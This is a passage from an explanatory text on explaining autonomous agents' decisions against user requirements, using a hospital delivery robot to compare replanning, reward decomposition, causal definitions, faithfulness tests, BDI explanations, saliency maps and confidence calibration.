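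The size of the target also matters. If it is only slightly better than the current value, the program may find a nearly identical policy, and the user will learn little from comparing the two. If it is too ambitious, there may be no policy that meets it. Sukkerd and colleagues therefore let the alternative miss the target at a penalty, as long as it still improves on the current policy. They leave the choice of penalty and target open.

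The designer has to supply the probabilities, a way of measuring each objective, the weights, and everyday words for all of them. Some objectives, such as intrusiveness, have no natural unit. A total intrusiveness of 7 would mean nothing to most people, so the robot reports how many places it would pass where it is somewhat or very intrusive. The computation requires one extra optimisation per objective, with a yes-or-no variable for every available action in every state, and problems of this type can become very slow to solve as they grow.

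"Not worth it" depends on the weights, which may not match the user's own. If a designer gave the ward corridor 3 points and the nurse would have given it 1, route B's total penalty would be 8.5 points under her weights, and she would prefer it. The explanation gives her a chance to notice the difference. Sukkerd and colleagues found that such explanations helped people judge whether a robot's plan matched a given set of preferences.

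### Comparing the rules that each path breaks

Kasenberg and colleagues, whose shop robot bought the glasses but not the watch, also plan again around the user's question. Their agent has rules in temporal logic that it can break if it must, and its answers are about those rules. Suppose the nurse asks, "Why did you keep out of the lobby?" In temporal logic, she is asking about G ¬*lobby*, "always not in the lobby". The program works through these steps:

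1. Check that the claim in the question is true. If the robot did go through the lobby, it corrects her.
2. Check whether any possible run would have made the claim false. If the lobby was locked, the robot replies that going through it was impossible.
3. Add the opposite of the claim, F *lobby*, as a rule that outranks all the others, and plan again. This gives the run through the lobby that breaks the robot's own rules the least.
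4. Compare the rules that the two runs break, starting with the highest priority. Weights decide between rules that have the same priority.

Route C breaks no rules and route A breaks R2, so the robot can answer that the lobby would have taken it too close to a person. The same question left Krarup and colleagues' system without a plan. This planner allows a useful answer because it treats a broken rule as a penalty and continues planning.

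The program also looks for the smallest set of facts that proves a rule was broken. For an "always" rule, one fact is enough, such as the robot being too close to a visitor at minute 3. To prove that something never happened, the program needs a fact for every step.

The comparison can also show that no rule determined the choice. In an example from Kasenberg and colleagues, the user asks the shop robot why it bought the glasses. The robot replies that it could have avoided buying them without breaking more important rules, and that it would then have bought the watch, which is just as good by its rules. Because the two options are equally good, an explanation that cited a rule for choosing the glasses over the watch would be made up.

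The program takes questions literally, which can lead to strange answers. F *lobby* requires only that the robot be in the lobby at some point. Suppose it could enter at the near end, where there is nobody, turn round and then take the service corridor, losing a minute and arriving after 10.5 minutes. If the deadline ranks below the distance requirement, this is the least bad run that visits the lobby, and the robot will explain that going into the lobby would have made it late. The nurse would instead have to ask why it didn't reach the ward by way of the lobby.

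The method can't handle chance events, because it compares the actual run with one definite alternative. It also scales badly, because the planner must track how far each rule has been satisfied or broken, along with the state of the world. Twenty rules with two possible conditions each can multiply the number of states by more than a million. Finally, when the alternative is impossible, the program doesn't try to identify the reason.

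### Splitting up a learned agent's reward

The methods so far rely on a planner that can solve the problem again. Many robots and game-playing programs are instead trained by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and receives numerical rewards. Removing a requirement from such an agent would mean changing its rewards and retraining it, which can take a long time.

Reward decomposition avoids this by keeping the rewards for different things apart during training. An ordinary agent learns *Q*(*s*, *a*), a prediction of the total reward it will collect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and then follows its usual behaviour, with later rewards counting for less. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, have the agent learn a separate prediction for each named part *c* of the reward, so that

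*Q*(*s*, *a*) = Σ *Q*_c(*s*, *a*).

To explain why the agent prefers action *a*₁ to *a*₂, the program subtracts the predictions part by part:

Δ_c = *Q*_c(*s*, *a*₁) − *Q*_c(*s*, *a*₂).

Suppose a learned version of the delivery robot is at the junction where it can turn into the service corridor or the lobby.

| Part of the reward | Service corridor minus lobby |
|---|---|
| keeping a distance from people | +4.0 |
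| avoiding collisions with objects | +3.5 |
| saving time | −2.5 |
| saving battery | −0.5 |
| total | +4.5 |

A table like this would be hard to read with a dozen parts, so Juozapaitis and colleagues define a minimal sufficient explanation as the fewest advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages. Here, keeping a distance is worth 4.0, which alone outweighs the disadvantages, which total 3.0. The robot can therefore report that it turned into the service corridor to keep its distance, although the lobby would have saved time.

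The minimal explanation shows that the distance requirement was sufficient for the choice, not that it changed the choice. The counterfactual test checks whether the requirement was necessary. It was not, because without the first row the total is still +0.5 and the robot would still turn into the service corridor.

Even deleting a row only approximates the counterfactual test, because every prediction in the table is for a robot that keeps behaving as it does now. If the robot no longer had to keep its distance, it might drive differently for the rest of the trip, which would change the predicted time and collisions too. Finding out would require retraining the robot.

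The accuracy of the parts also depends on the training method. An earlier method, HRA, trains each part as if the agent would pursue only that part from then on. In a small grid world with gold, treasure and cliffs, the HRA agent ended up directly below the treasure and kept walking into a wall. The reason was visible in its separate predictions. Taking the treasure would end the game, and the part for gold predicted that the agent could still collect gold first, but the agent never went to get it. Juozapaitis and colleagues instead update every part assuming that the agent's next action will be the one with the highest total. They prove that for an agent that stores its values in a table, this method converges to the correct value for each part.

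Their most instructive result comes from a simulated moon lander. Designers often add "shaping" rewards to guide an agent while it learns, and this one received them for approaching the landing pad and for slowing down, among other things. The decomposition showed that these rewards almost entirely determined the lander's choices near the pad, where one would expect the penalty for crashing to matter most. This is a strength of the method, because an operator who had asked the lander not to crash might otherwise assume that this was why it fired its engine. But the method can only identify the influence of parts of the reward that the designer separated and named before training, and such a part isn't necessarily something the user asked for.

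Once the agent is trained, explanations take almost no computation, since the program only has to subtract numbers it already has. Each explanation covers one action, and Sukkerd and colleagues say this is how the technique differs from their own, which compares whole policies. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* extends the technique to actor-critic methods, a widely used family where the agent learns its policy separately from its predictions of reward. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists several systems that combine decomposed rewards with other kinds of explanation.

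### When two requirements rule out the same route

The learned robot had two reasons to avoid the lobby, and either was strong enough on its own. The same can happen with strict requirements. Suppose the nurse adds R4, "keep off wet floors", and a cleaner is mopping the lobby. Route A now breaks both R2 and R4.

| Requirements dropped | Fastest permitted route |
|---|---|
| R2, distance | C, service corridor |
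| R4, wet floors | C, service corridor |
| R2 and R4 | A, lobby |
| R3, ward corridor | B, ward corridor |

R2 and R4 each rule out the lobby, so dropping only one of them changes nothing. A robot that tests one requirement at a time would conclude that neither mattered. It would find only R3, and if the nurse asked about the lobby, it might cite the rule about the ward corridor.

Lawyers and philosophers know this as a failure of the "but-for" test, which says that one thing causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) discusses a forest fire that starts when lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match. Either alone would have been enough, so removing just one would not have prevented the fire, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither had anything to do with it.

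Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's approach describes a situation with variables and equations, and then tests a possible cause while holding some of the other variables fixed. For the lobby, the equation is

lobby ruled out = R2 or R4.

Their definition has three versions, which differ in how they allow other variables to be fixed. The original version (2001) and the updated version (2005) allow values that differ from the actual ones. We can therefore suppose that R4 is not in force, see that R2 then decides the matter, and call R2 a cause. By the same argument, R4 is a cause. The modified version (2015) allows other variables to be fixed only at their actual values. R4 is actually in force, so dropping R2 alone never opens the lobby. Dropping both does, so R2 and R4 together are the cause, and each is "part of a cause". The deadline is not a cause in any version, because every route meets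 it.

The extra freedom in the original version lets too much count as a cause. In one of Halpern's examples, *A* loads *B*'s gun, *B* doesn't shoot, and *C* shoots the prisoner with another gun. Under the original version, *A*'s loading counts as a cause of death because it would have mattered if *B* had fired and *C* had not. A robot could make the same mistake. Suppose it also has a rule to stay out of the lobby during fire drills, and there is no drill today. Under the original version, that rule could count as a cause of its detour. The updated and modified versions avoid this.

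Another test, the legal scholar Richard Wright's NESS test, counts something as a cause if it is a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions. R2 and the visitor's position are together sufficient to rule out the lobby, but the visitor's position alone isn't, so R2 counts as a cause. R4 counts as one for the same reason. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) gives conditions under which a definition based on this test agrees with the Halpern-Pearl definition.

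The choice of variables can change which requirement counts as the cause. Suppose the robot's software checks R2 first and discards the lobby as soon as it fails, without checking R4. This resembles another standard example, in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's breaks it just before Billy's would have. Halpern adds variables for whose rock hits. For the robot, we would add variables for which check rejected the lobby. The R4 check didn't reject it, and if we hold that fact fixed and drop R2, the lobby is no longer ruled out. By this account, R2 is the cause and R4 was only a backup. Halpern regards this sensitivity to the choice of variables as an advantage, since by including such variables we signal that the mechanism matters to us.

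An engineer debugging the software may well want to know which check came first, but it is more useful for the nurse to hear about both requirements. If the robot cites only R2 and she relaxes it, the robot will still avoid the lobby and she will think it has ignored her. Methods that look for the shortest sufficient reason are prone to this mistake. The minimal explanation in reward decomposition left out collisions. Kasenberg and colleagues' shop robot also gives a minimal answer when a user asks why an alternative would have been worse. It lists just enough of the rules the alternative would have broken to outweigh those the robot actually broke.

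If the user asks about one particular route, the robot only has to check that route against each requirement, rather than test every combination of requirements. It can then answer, "The lobby would have taken me within 0.6 m of a person and across a wet floor. You would have to relax both rules before I could go that way." To answer a broader question, such as why it didn't take any faster route, it has to search for conflict sets and correction sets, which takes more computation.

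## When is the cited requirement the real reason?

To find out which requirements changed the delivery robot's route, we assumed that it has a planner that works from the nurse's requirements and can solve the problem again without one of them. Many machines work differently, but any of them could still print "I took the service corridor because you told me to stay a metre from people". Whether that explanation is true depends on where the requirement sits in the machine.

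| Design | Where the requirements are | What an explanation can draw on |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | in the search for a route | the checks that ruled out each alternative |
| Learned controller | in the rewards used for training | the controller's behaviour and its predictions of reward |
| Separate monitor | outside the controller | measurements of the finished trip |

A planner rejects the lobby because a check of the distance requirement (R2) fails, and the robot can take its explanation directly from that check. A learned controller doesn't check R2 while it drives. Its designers turned the requirements into rewards and trained a neural network until it earned high rewards, but there may be more than one way to earn the same rewards. A separate monitor takes no part in the decision. It computes the margins from a record of the trip and matches them to the list of requirements.

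### The robot that prefers smooth floors

Suppose the hospital buys a delivery robot that learned its behaviour in a simulator. There, crowded areas had rough matting and quiet ones had smooth vinyl, so a robot that stayed on vinyl rarely came close to anyone and earned nearly the full reward. In the real hospital, only the service corridor has a smooth floor. The robot takes route C, and a monitor reports that it did so to keep a metre from people.

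The monitor's measurements are correct. The robot kept its distance with 0.2 m to spare, and going through the lobby would have taken it too close to a visitor. But the explanation gives the wrong reason, because the robot avoided the lobby on account of its floor. Nobody may notice the error until the hospital lays vinyl in the lobby and the robot drives through the crowd.

Better measurements would not help the monitor. A second robot might drive identically because it really does avoid people. The two robots would leave identical records, so the monitor would give the same explanation for both, and it would be false for one of them. Sheh and Monteath call an explanation "post-hoc rationalisation" if it comes from an observer with no inside information, and "introspective" if it comes from the process that made the decision, with a continuum in between.

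*Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (Marfil, Bustos and Bandera, 2026) sorts robots' explanations by the three levels of Judea Pearl's "ladder of causation", which are association, intervention and counterfactuals. The monitor's record provides evidence only of an association between the robot taking the slow route and keeping its distance. "Because you told me to" is a counterfactual claim about what this robot would have done without the instruction.

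Vineis and colleagues' framework for explaining language-model agents has the same limit, since it works only from an agent's log. For a test of the framework, a human annotator built reference reports from 32 logs. By a strict count, the framework's reports recovered an average of 82% of the requirement entries in these references, compared with 6% for reports that a language model produced in one step. The framework's reports therefore describe the contents of the log well. However, a log could show that an agent booked a hotel within the user's price limit without showing whether it would have booked the same hotel if there had been no limit.

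### Changing the requirement

An evaluator can also use the counterfactual test to check an explanation of a planner's decision, in two ways. Removing everything the explanation cites should change the decision (comprehensiveness), and keeping only what it cites should preserve it (sufficiency). *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations* (2026) lists both among existing tests for other kinds of model. An explanation that cites R2 and the ward corridor rule (R3) passes both tests. One that cites only R2 fails the sufficiency test, because a robot with no other requirement would use the ward corridor.

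Changing a requirement that was built into a learned controller's rewards means retraining the controller. But many newer robots use vision-language-action models, neural networks that take camera images and a written instruction as input and turn them into movements. An evaluator can change the instruction while keeping the scene the same.

Jiang, Cao and colleagues did this in *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) with two such models and two related ones that also learn to predict how a scene will change. In one set of simulated tasks, all four succeeded at least 98% of the time with the original instructions, so a monitor would have reported that the robot picked up each object because somebody asked for it. When the researchers then asked for a different object that was in view and within reach, the robot still went for the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials, depending on the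 model, and for the requested one in only 0.5% to 13%. Real robots running two of the models did much the same.

One likely cause is that training data often pair a scene with a single task, so a model can infer the task from the picture. *LangForce* (2026) describes a model that trained without instructions and succeeded 44.6% of the time across 24 tasks, compared with 47.8% for one that had them.

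Those instructions specify what to do, whereas the nurse's distance requirement is about how to do it. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined this kind of requirement separately in *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*. They took 390 failed attempts by three general-purpose models and reran each in three ways.

| What changed in the new attempt | Success rate |
|---|---|
| only the random seed | 28.2% |
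| a correction added to the instruction | 12.8% |
| the same correction with its content reversed | 11.8% |

The corrections did not clearly work better than their opposites, which suggests that the models made little use of what the corrections said.

Another of their tasks resembles the nurse's problem. A transparent barrier blocks one side of a carrot, and the robot arm's instruction is to approach from the open side. In every model's successful attempts, the arm passed over the barrier. The models couldn't see the barrier, so the instruction was their only information about how to avoid it, though this also makes the task unlike most real ones. All of these experiments used one type of arm in one simulator.

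Such models do respond to language. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the instructions for another set of tasks with unrelated sentences, success fell from at least 97% to between 4% and 12%. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff (2026) found that two of the same models reacted strongly to empty instructions and altered directional words, but only weakly to rephrasing. Jiang and colleagues could also identify the newly requested object from the models' internal activity with a simple classifier, but the robot still reached for the old one. So finding the distance requirement represented inside a network doesn't show that the requirement steers the robot.

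The behaviour also has to change in the direction that the new requirement specifies, since a robot might change its behaviour because it is confused. Park and colleagues measured this by comparing the robot's movements under each correction and its opposite. Models with extra training on descriptions of each stage of a movement followed the stated direction in about 84% of attempts, compared with 53% for models without it and 50% by chance. The models with extra training still failed the barrier task. A robot that passes this test for "move left" may fail it for "stay a metre away".

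### Predicting new cases

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes another test, originally for language models. An observer sees a model's answer, with or without its explanation, and predicts how the model will answer a slightly different question. If the explanation is faithful, it should make the predictions more accurate.

For the learned delivery robot, the evaluator can work out what each possible reason predicts.

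| Situation | If distance is the reason | If smooth floors are the reason |
|---|---|---|
| an ordinary busy day | service corridor | service corridor |
| the lobby is empty | lobby | service corridor |
| the lobby is crowded but has new vinyl | service corridor | lobby |

This test doesn't require retraining, because the evaluator changes the hospital instead of the requirement. But the evaluator has to choose the cases carefully. On ordinary days both reasons predict the same route, so a false explanation can keep producing correct predictions, as it did for the robot with the outdated map. Sheh and Monteath warn that a post-hoc explanation may hold only for situations like those it was based on, and that in general the only way to find where it fails is to try more cases. The evaluator also has to think of smooth floors, and if nobody does, the robot might pass every test.

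### Planting a known cause

An evaluator can supply a reason instead of having to guess it. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes a test in which the evaluator inserts something into a model's input, then records whether the insertion changed the decision and whether the explanation mentions it. A faithful explanation mentions the insertion if and only if it changed the decision. The score is the correlation between these two yes-or-no results over many cases.

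For a robot, the insertion could be an extra rule, such as "keep off the blue floor markings". Here are some invented results for 100 trips:

| | Explanation cites the rule | Explanation doesn't cite it |
|---|---|---|
| the rule changed the route | 36 | 4 |
| the rule changed nothing | 30 | 30 |

The correlation is

(36 × 30 − 4 × 30) / √(40 × 60 × 66 × 34) ≈ 0.41.

The rule appears in the explanations for 90% of the trips where it mattered, but also for half of those where it didn't. If it appeared in every explanation, no real influence would be missed, but citing the rule would carry no information about whether it mattered, so there would be no correlation to compute.

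This score has the same weakness as the but-for test. When a visitor and a wet floor each rule out the lobby, adding one rule changes nothing if the other is already in place, so an explanation would score worse for mentioning the added rule. To avoid this, the evaluator can plant a rule where no other rule has the same effect.

### Unstated reasons and false beliefs

Even a planner's choices can depend on preferences that are not on the user's list. The manufacturer might have programmed the delivery robot to favour wide corridors because they cause less wear on its wheels. If that preference settles a choice between two routes, and the explanation program can cite only the nurse's three requirements, it will cite a requirement that did not affect the choice. The program needs to be able to report that none of the nurse's requirements decided the route.

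Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, allows for a wider range of reasons. A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is a program that holds explicit beliefs about the world and desires, or goals, and commits itself to plans for achieving them, which are its intentions. Winikoff explains its actions by its desires, its beliefs and its "valuings", which are preferences between options. In one example an agent fetches its staff card on the way to getting coffee. The full explanation has six parts:

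- It wanted coffee from the kitchen.
- It had its own card.
- A staff card was available.
- Ann, the colleague with a coffee machine, was not in her office.
- It preferred its own card to a colleague's.
- It preferred kitchen coffee to coffee from the shop.

If the user asks why the machine didn't take a colleague's card, the only parts of the explanation left are that it had its own card and preferred to use it. That preference is needed to explain the choice, even if nobody stated it as a requirement.

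A planner can also apply the right requirement to wrong information about the world. If the robot's camera mistakes a coat stand in the lobby for a visitor, the planner rejects the lobby under R2. The explanation "you told me to stay a metre from people" is then faithful and would pass all three tests, and relaxing R2 would make the planner accept the lobby. But the nurse should correct the robot's mistake rather than change the requirement, and she can do that only if the explanation also includes where the robot detected a person.

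Explanations can resolve such differences through "model reconciliation". *The Mirror Agent Model* (2026) describes this as proposing changes that bring the observer's model and the agent's into agreement. If the nurse doesn't know that the lobby is crowded, telling her solves the problem. In the coat stand case, the robot's model has to change.

A false belief is easier to find if the machine stores it explicitly. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) describes a robot whose information all passes through both a BDI agent, which makes the main decisions, and a component that builds explanations. Learned networks do only narrower jobs such as recognising objects. The camera's mistake would appear as a belief that an operator could look up, but the operator still could not see why the network mistook a coat stand for a person.

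### Tracing decisions back to requirements

Tracing means recording the link between a decision and a requirement when the machine makes the decision, so nobody has to guess it later. The coffee-fetching prototype of Rodriguez and colleagues starts with a user story, a short statement of what someone wants and why. In this story, a researcher wants coffee in order to finish a paper's experiments. Developers and experts in the field then write system stories, which restate the need from the agent's point of view and list conditions for acceptable behaviour. For example, the kitchen plan is applicable if the agent believes a staff card is available when it adopts the goal of getting coffee.

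When a user asks why the agent chose the kitchen, the program looks up the story whose identifier was logged with that decision and checks the verification reports to confirm that the decision complied with the story. Rodriguez and colleagues deliberately put a range of errors into their agent, and the system detected them.

Tracing can also mislead, because it relies on a programmer's code to record the right identifier in the log. If the programmer attached the wrong one, the explanation could cite an irrelevant requirement and still have a complete record to support it. An evaluator could test for this by planting wrong identifiers as well as wrong behaviour.

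The stories in the example also specify only when a plan is applicable. The agent had no money and Ann was out, so the kitchen was the only option and the story explains the choice. With money, the agent could also have used the shop plan, and only a preference could explain why it went to the kitchen.

### Reading reasons from an agent's goals

BDI agents suit this kind of explanation because their plans already contain reasons. A plan has a trigger, a condition that must hold, and a list of steps, some of which may be goals with plans of their own. The plans therefore form a hierarchy that a program can follow upwards from any action.

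In *The "Why did you do that?" Button*, Koeman, Dennis and colleagues record the important events as an agent runs, then work backwards through them to explain its actions. The agent performed an action because it had selected a plan containing that action. It selected the plan because an event had triggered it and the plan's condition matched the agent's beliefs. The answer stops there unless the user asks for more. If a robot lifted some rubble partly because it believed it was at a certain position, the user can click on that belief and trace it back to a sensor reading. The developers of a program that guides unmanned aircraft around oil rigs thought such answers would be useful to their users, but Koeman and colleagues had not yet formally evaluated the prototype.

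A full chain of reasons can be long. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (Wang, Calandra and Klös, 2025) offers two algorithms for keeping explanations short, based on a survey of what people want from a kitchen robot. One is for deciding when to explain. For each action, the robot keeps a set of actions that the user would expect next. If its next action is not in the set, the robot explains that action and adds it to the set.

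The other algorithm decides what to include. Let γ(π) be the condition of plan π. The robot collects the conditions of its current plan and of every plan above it in the hierarchy:

Γ = ⋃ γ(π).

It then looks ahead for the first action that will change one of these conditions, and reports the conditions together with the steps up to that action. For example, a user asks the robot to load used cups into the dishwasher, and it drives to the dishwasher without picking up any cups. The relevant condition is that the dishwasher door is closed, and the action that changes it is opening the door. The robot can therefore explain that it is going to the dishwasher to open it, because the door is closed. (The formula in the paper takes conditions only from the plans above the current one, but the accompanying description includes the current plan's own condition, which this example seems to need.)

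Explanations like this are introspective because the agent actually used these conditions to select its plan. But they omit any reason the programmer didn't write down as a condition. One explanation in the survey mentions that the robot can't open the dishwasher while holding items, which is a better answer to why it didn't fetch the cups first. If the programmer only put the steps in the right order, the agent contains no record of that reason.

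The algorithm for when to explain also tracks only which action follows which, not why. If the delivery robot turned into the service corridor on Monday because of a visitor and on Tuesday because of a wet floor, it would explain the turn only on Monday. Wang, Calandra and Klös have so far demonstrated the algorithms only in a simulated household.

### Plausible or true?

All of this takes work, and Sheh and Monteath doubt that every user needs it. They would sometimes give a surprised user a plausible story instead. They argue that the user's idea of how the robot behaves differs from how it actually behaves, and that the explanation is meant to close this gap. The true reason may not help. In their example, a decision tree needs so many if-then rules to approximate a simple diagonal boundary that a person learns no more from them than from the weights of a neural network. They also point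 out that much human decision-making is unconscious, so we often accept explanations from one another that are only good theories.

This position is reasonable for a household robot. If "I keep away from crowds" correctly predicts what the robot does in one family's home, the family may not care how the type of floor affects where it goes.

The objection from safety is that nobody knows in advance how people will use an explanation. The nurse may ask for one on Monday out of curiosity, but if the robot hits a visitor on Friday, an investigator will read that explanation in the log. "I keep away from people" would have given everyone the right expectations about the smooth-floor robot until the lobby got new vinyl flooring. Accidents tend to happen in unusual situations, and an explanation can be plausible without covering them.

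Sheh and Monteath accept much of this, since they require the true reason in accident investigations. But they acknowledge that users may not be able to tell a true explanation from a merely plausible one. That makes it hard to reserve plausible explanations for harmless occasions, because a user who can't tell the difference can't know when to ask for the true reason.

An explanation can be short and easy to understand without being false. A planner's explanation can leave out most of the search and still name the requirement that ruled out the lobby. A monitor without access to the robot's reasons for choosing its route can limit its report to what it measured: "The service corridor kept me a metre from people, and the lobby would not have." The nurse can check both parts of that report, and neither implies that the robot will change its route if she relaxes the rule.

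## How do saliency maps and confidence scores compare?

Linking a learned robot's behaviour to a stated requirement takes retraining or careful experiments. Saliency maps and confidence scores are much easier to get. A program can compute them from the robot's network and camera images without anyone writing down what the robot should do. But neither method takes the nurse's requirements as input, so neither can be used to identify one of them.

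### How to make a saliency map

Suppose the network turns a camera image into a score *S* for the lobby, and a higher score makes the robot more likely to go that way. A gradient map shows for each pixel how much *S* would change if that pixel became very slightly brighter. For pixel *x*ᵢ this is the derivative ∂*S*/∂*x*ᵢ.

A perturbation map comes from larger changes. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020), in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, made such maps for an agent that plays a simple war game:

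1. Record the reward that the network predicts for an action.
2. Change one unit on the board, for instance by removing a tank, turning an enemy into a friend or altering the unit's health by 30%.
3. Run the network again and take the absolute difference between the two predictions.
4. Repeat this for the other units, and colour each one by the size of its difference.

Other methods blur or grey out patches of the image instead.

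Gradient and perturbation maps can disagree about the same picture. Suppose the lobby's score depends on the distance *d* to the nearest person:

*S* = 10 / (1 + e^(−20(*d* − 1))).

The score is a smooth step, close to 0 when somebody is well within a metre and close to 10 when nobody is near. With a visitor at 0.6 m, the score is about 0.003 and its slope is only 0.07 per metre, compared with 50 per metre at 1 m. A gradient map would therefore leave the visitor almost dark, although he is the reason for the low score. A perturbation map would show him brightly, because removing him raises the score to 10. Shadow prices missed the shortcut through the lobby because they too measure only the effects of very small changes.

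Integrated gradients, one of the methods that Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) examine in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reduces this problem by adding up gradients along a path from a neutral baseline image *x̄* to the real image *x*:

(*x* − *x̄*) × ∫₀¹ ∂*S*(*x̄* + α(*x* − *x̄*))/∂*x* dα.

If the baseline is a picture of the empty lobby, the visitor's pixels together account for the whole 10-point drop. But the map depends on which baseline someone chooses.

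One weakness of perturbation is that the robot never meets a blurred or greyed-out visitor. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, point out that a network's response to such images may not be well defined. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore requires a faithful method to use only alterations that appeared in the model's training. As in the counterfactual test, changing one thing at a time can also hide a cause. If a visitor and a wet floor each rule out the lobby, both stay dark on the map. Zuo, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, criticise earlier perturbation methods for ignoring such joint effects.

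### Where the input mattered

A patch's brightness shows how much it affects the score. Suppose removing the visitor raises the lobby's score from 3 to 7. For a second robot, whose job is to hand leaflets to visitors, removing the visitor lowers the score from 7 to 3. The score changes by 4 in both cases, so the two maps show the visitor as equally bright, even though the first robot is avoiding him and the second is looking for him.

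Some maps show whether each pixel counts for or against a choice, which would distinguish these two robots. The nurse still couldn't tell whether the visitor counts against the lobby because of the one-metre requirement, a penalty for collisions or the delay that people cause, since all three involve the same pixels. The deadline doesn't appear in the camera image, so no map of that image can mark it.

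A saliency map can still show which part of an image influenced the machine, which a requirement-based explanation does not. If the camera mistakes a coat stand for a visitor, a map that highlights the coat stand would show the nurse what to move. A map might also reveal a cause that nobody has thought of. For example, a highlighted patch of vinyl would be a good hint that the robot prefers smooth floors.

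### Randomised networks and mirrored games

These benefits depend on the map reflecting what the network has learned. Adebayo and colleagues tested this with image classifiers by replacing the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputing the maps. The plain gradient map changed, as it should, and so did GradCAM, which uses gradients at the network's last convolutional layer. But Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, produced the same map no matter how many layers they randomized.

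After several stages of randomisation, the integrated gradients map still showed the outline of a bird and looked almost unchanged to a person, although the signs of its values no longer matched the original. Adebayo and colleagues found that some maps closely resemble the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without any training. A map like that would highlight the visitor in the lobby even if the robot had never learned to avoid people.

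In another test, they shuffled the labels on the training images, so networks could only memorise them. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit for a network that had learned nothing about digits. They compare this to shuffling the diagnoses attached to CT scans. An explanation that stays the same after the shuffle can't show how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

Atrey and colleagues studied agents that play computer games, where people use saliency maps to explain behaviour over many steps. They collected 46 claims from 11 papers. Forty of the claims used a map to explain what an agent had learned or why it acted as it did, and only three had any further experimental support.

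In Breakout, the player bounces a ball to knock bricks out of a wall, and agents often open a gap at one side. One popular claim was that a bright gap on the saliency map suggests the agent has learned to aim at it. If so, mirroring the wall should move the bright area to the other side with the gap. In the experiment it didn't, even when the researchers also mirrored the ball and paddle.

In the maze game Amidar, the maps had a different problem. They marked the displayed score as important, and changing the score did make the agent play worse. But the maps looked much the same whether the agent played slightly worse or much worse. The correlation between changes in reward and changes in the maps' brightness was between 0.04 and 0.27. The researchers concluded that saliency maps are good for suggesting hypotheses about an agent, but that testing those hypotheses requires experiments.

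### Maps combined with experiments

Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, follow this advice. They add up the saliency within each object, such as the ball or the bricks, and track the totals during training. In Breakout, agents trained with two related methods, DQN and QR-DQN, ended up with about 60% of their saliency on the bricks, compared with about 20% for agents trained with A2C and PPO.

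The team then changed the colour of the bricks. The agents with the high share failed almost completely at some stages of training, while the others played as before. Changing the wall and the score display had no measurable effect on any agent. So the maps had predicted a weakness that the agents' ordinary scores did not reveal, and the prediction held for several ways of making the maps.

Another experiment used a version of Pong with a second ball that earned no reward. The agents' maps continued to mark this ball, and when the agents could reach only one of the two balls, they sometimes went for the unrewarded one. An explanation limited to parts of the reward would have missed this influence, because the second ball wasn't part of the reward. This is good evidence that saliency maps can reveal unwanted influences, but the researchers had to define the objects and run the behavioural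 tests themselves.

Measuring faithfulness is still a problem. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) warns that the results of tests that hide parts of an image depend on how large those parts are and what replaces them. For example, Zuo and colleagues trained a separate network to produce maps, and on Super Mario Bros one of its faithfulness scores was 67.5% when the game's background filled the hidden areas and 51.7% when black did. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a guide to reporting such methods, still asks researchers to run at least one of the 2018 randomisation tests.

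A map can also be roughly right about how much something mattered but wrong about the direction of its effect. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared importance scores for 116 features inside a language model with the effects of changing those features. SHAP, a widely used way of dividing a prediction among its inputs, had a correlation of about 0.26 with the size of the effects in tests with a linear classifier, and close to zero with their direction. A map with that fault could correctly show that the visitor mattered but wrongly imply that he attracted the robot.

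All these tests are indirect because nobody knows a large network's true reasons. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) avoid this problem in *A Differentiable Atari VCS* by rewriting the Atari 2600 games console as a program in which every step is known and gradients can flow from the screen back to the memory. The program reproduces all 64 supported games exactly. Researchers can use it to compare a gradient map with the mechanism that produced each pixel. So far the team has done this only informally, for the path from the joystick to the screen, and the mechanism belongs to the console rather than to an agent that plays on it.

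### What a calibrated 70% means

A confidence score has a clearer standard of accuracy than a saliency map. It is calibrated if it matches how often the machine succeeds. Here are invented results for a delivery robot that displays its chance of meeting every requirement before each trip:

| Displayed confidence | Trips | Trips that met every requirement | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 200 | 182 | 91% |
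| 70% | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| 50% | 40 | 30 | 75% |

The robot's confidence scores are well calibrated at 70% and 90%, but far too low at 50%. Calibration alone doesn't make a score informative. The robot succeeded on 282 of 340 trips, so it could have displayed 83% every time and been perfectly calibrated, but the nurse would have learned nothing about which trips to worry about.

Even an informative score can leave out what she needs. Suppose the robot displays 70% on both Monday and Tuesday. On Monday the lift is slow and the robot may be late, so she could allow more time. On Tuesday the lift is fine but the service corridor is full of people, so she could ask someone to clear it. The score is the same on both days, so it doesn't help her choose between these remedies.

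### One probability for each requirement

The robot could instead estimate the probability of meeting each requirement separately. This table assumes breaches of different requirements are independent, so the last column is the product of the separate probabilities.

| Trip | R1, deadline | R2, distance | R3, ward corridor | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, service corridor | 72% | 97% | 100% | 70% |
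| Tuesday, service corridor | 98% | 71% | 100% | 70% |
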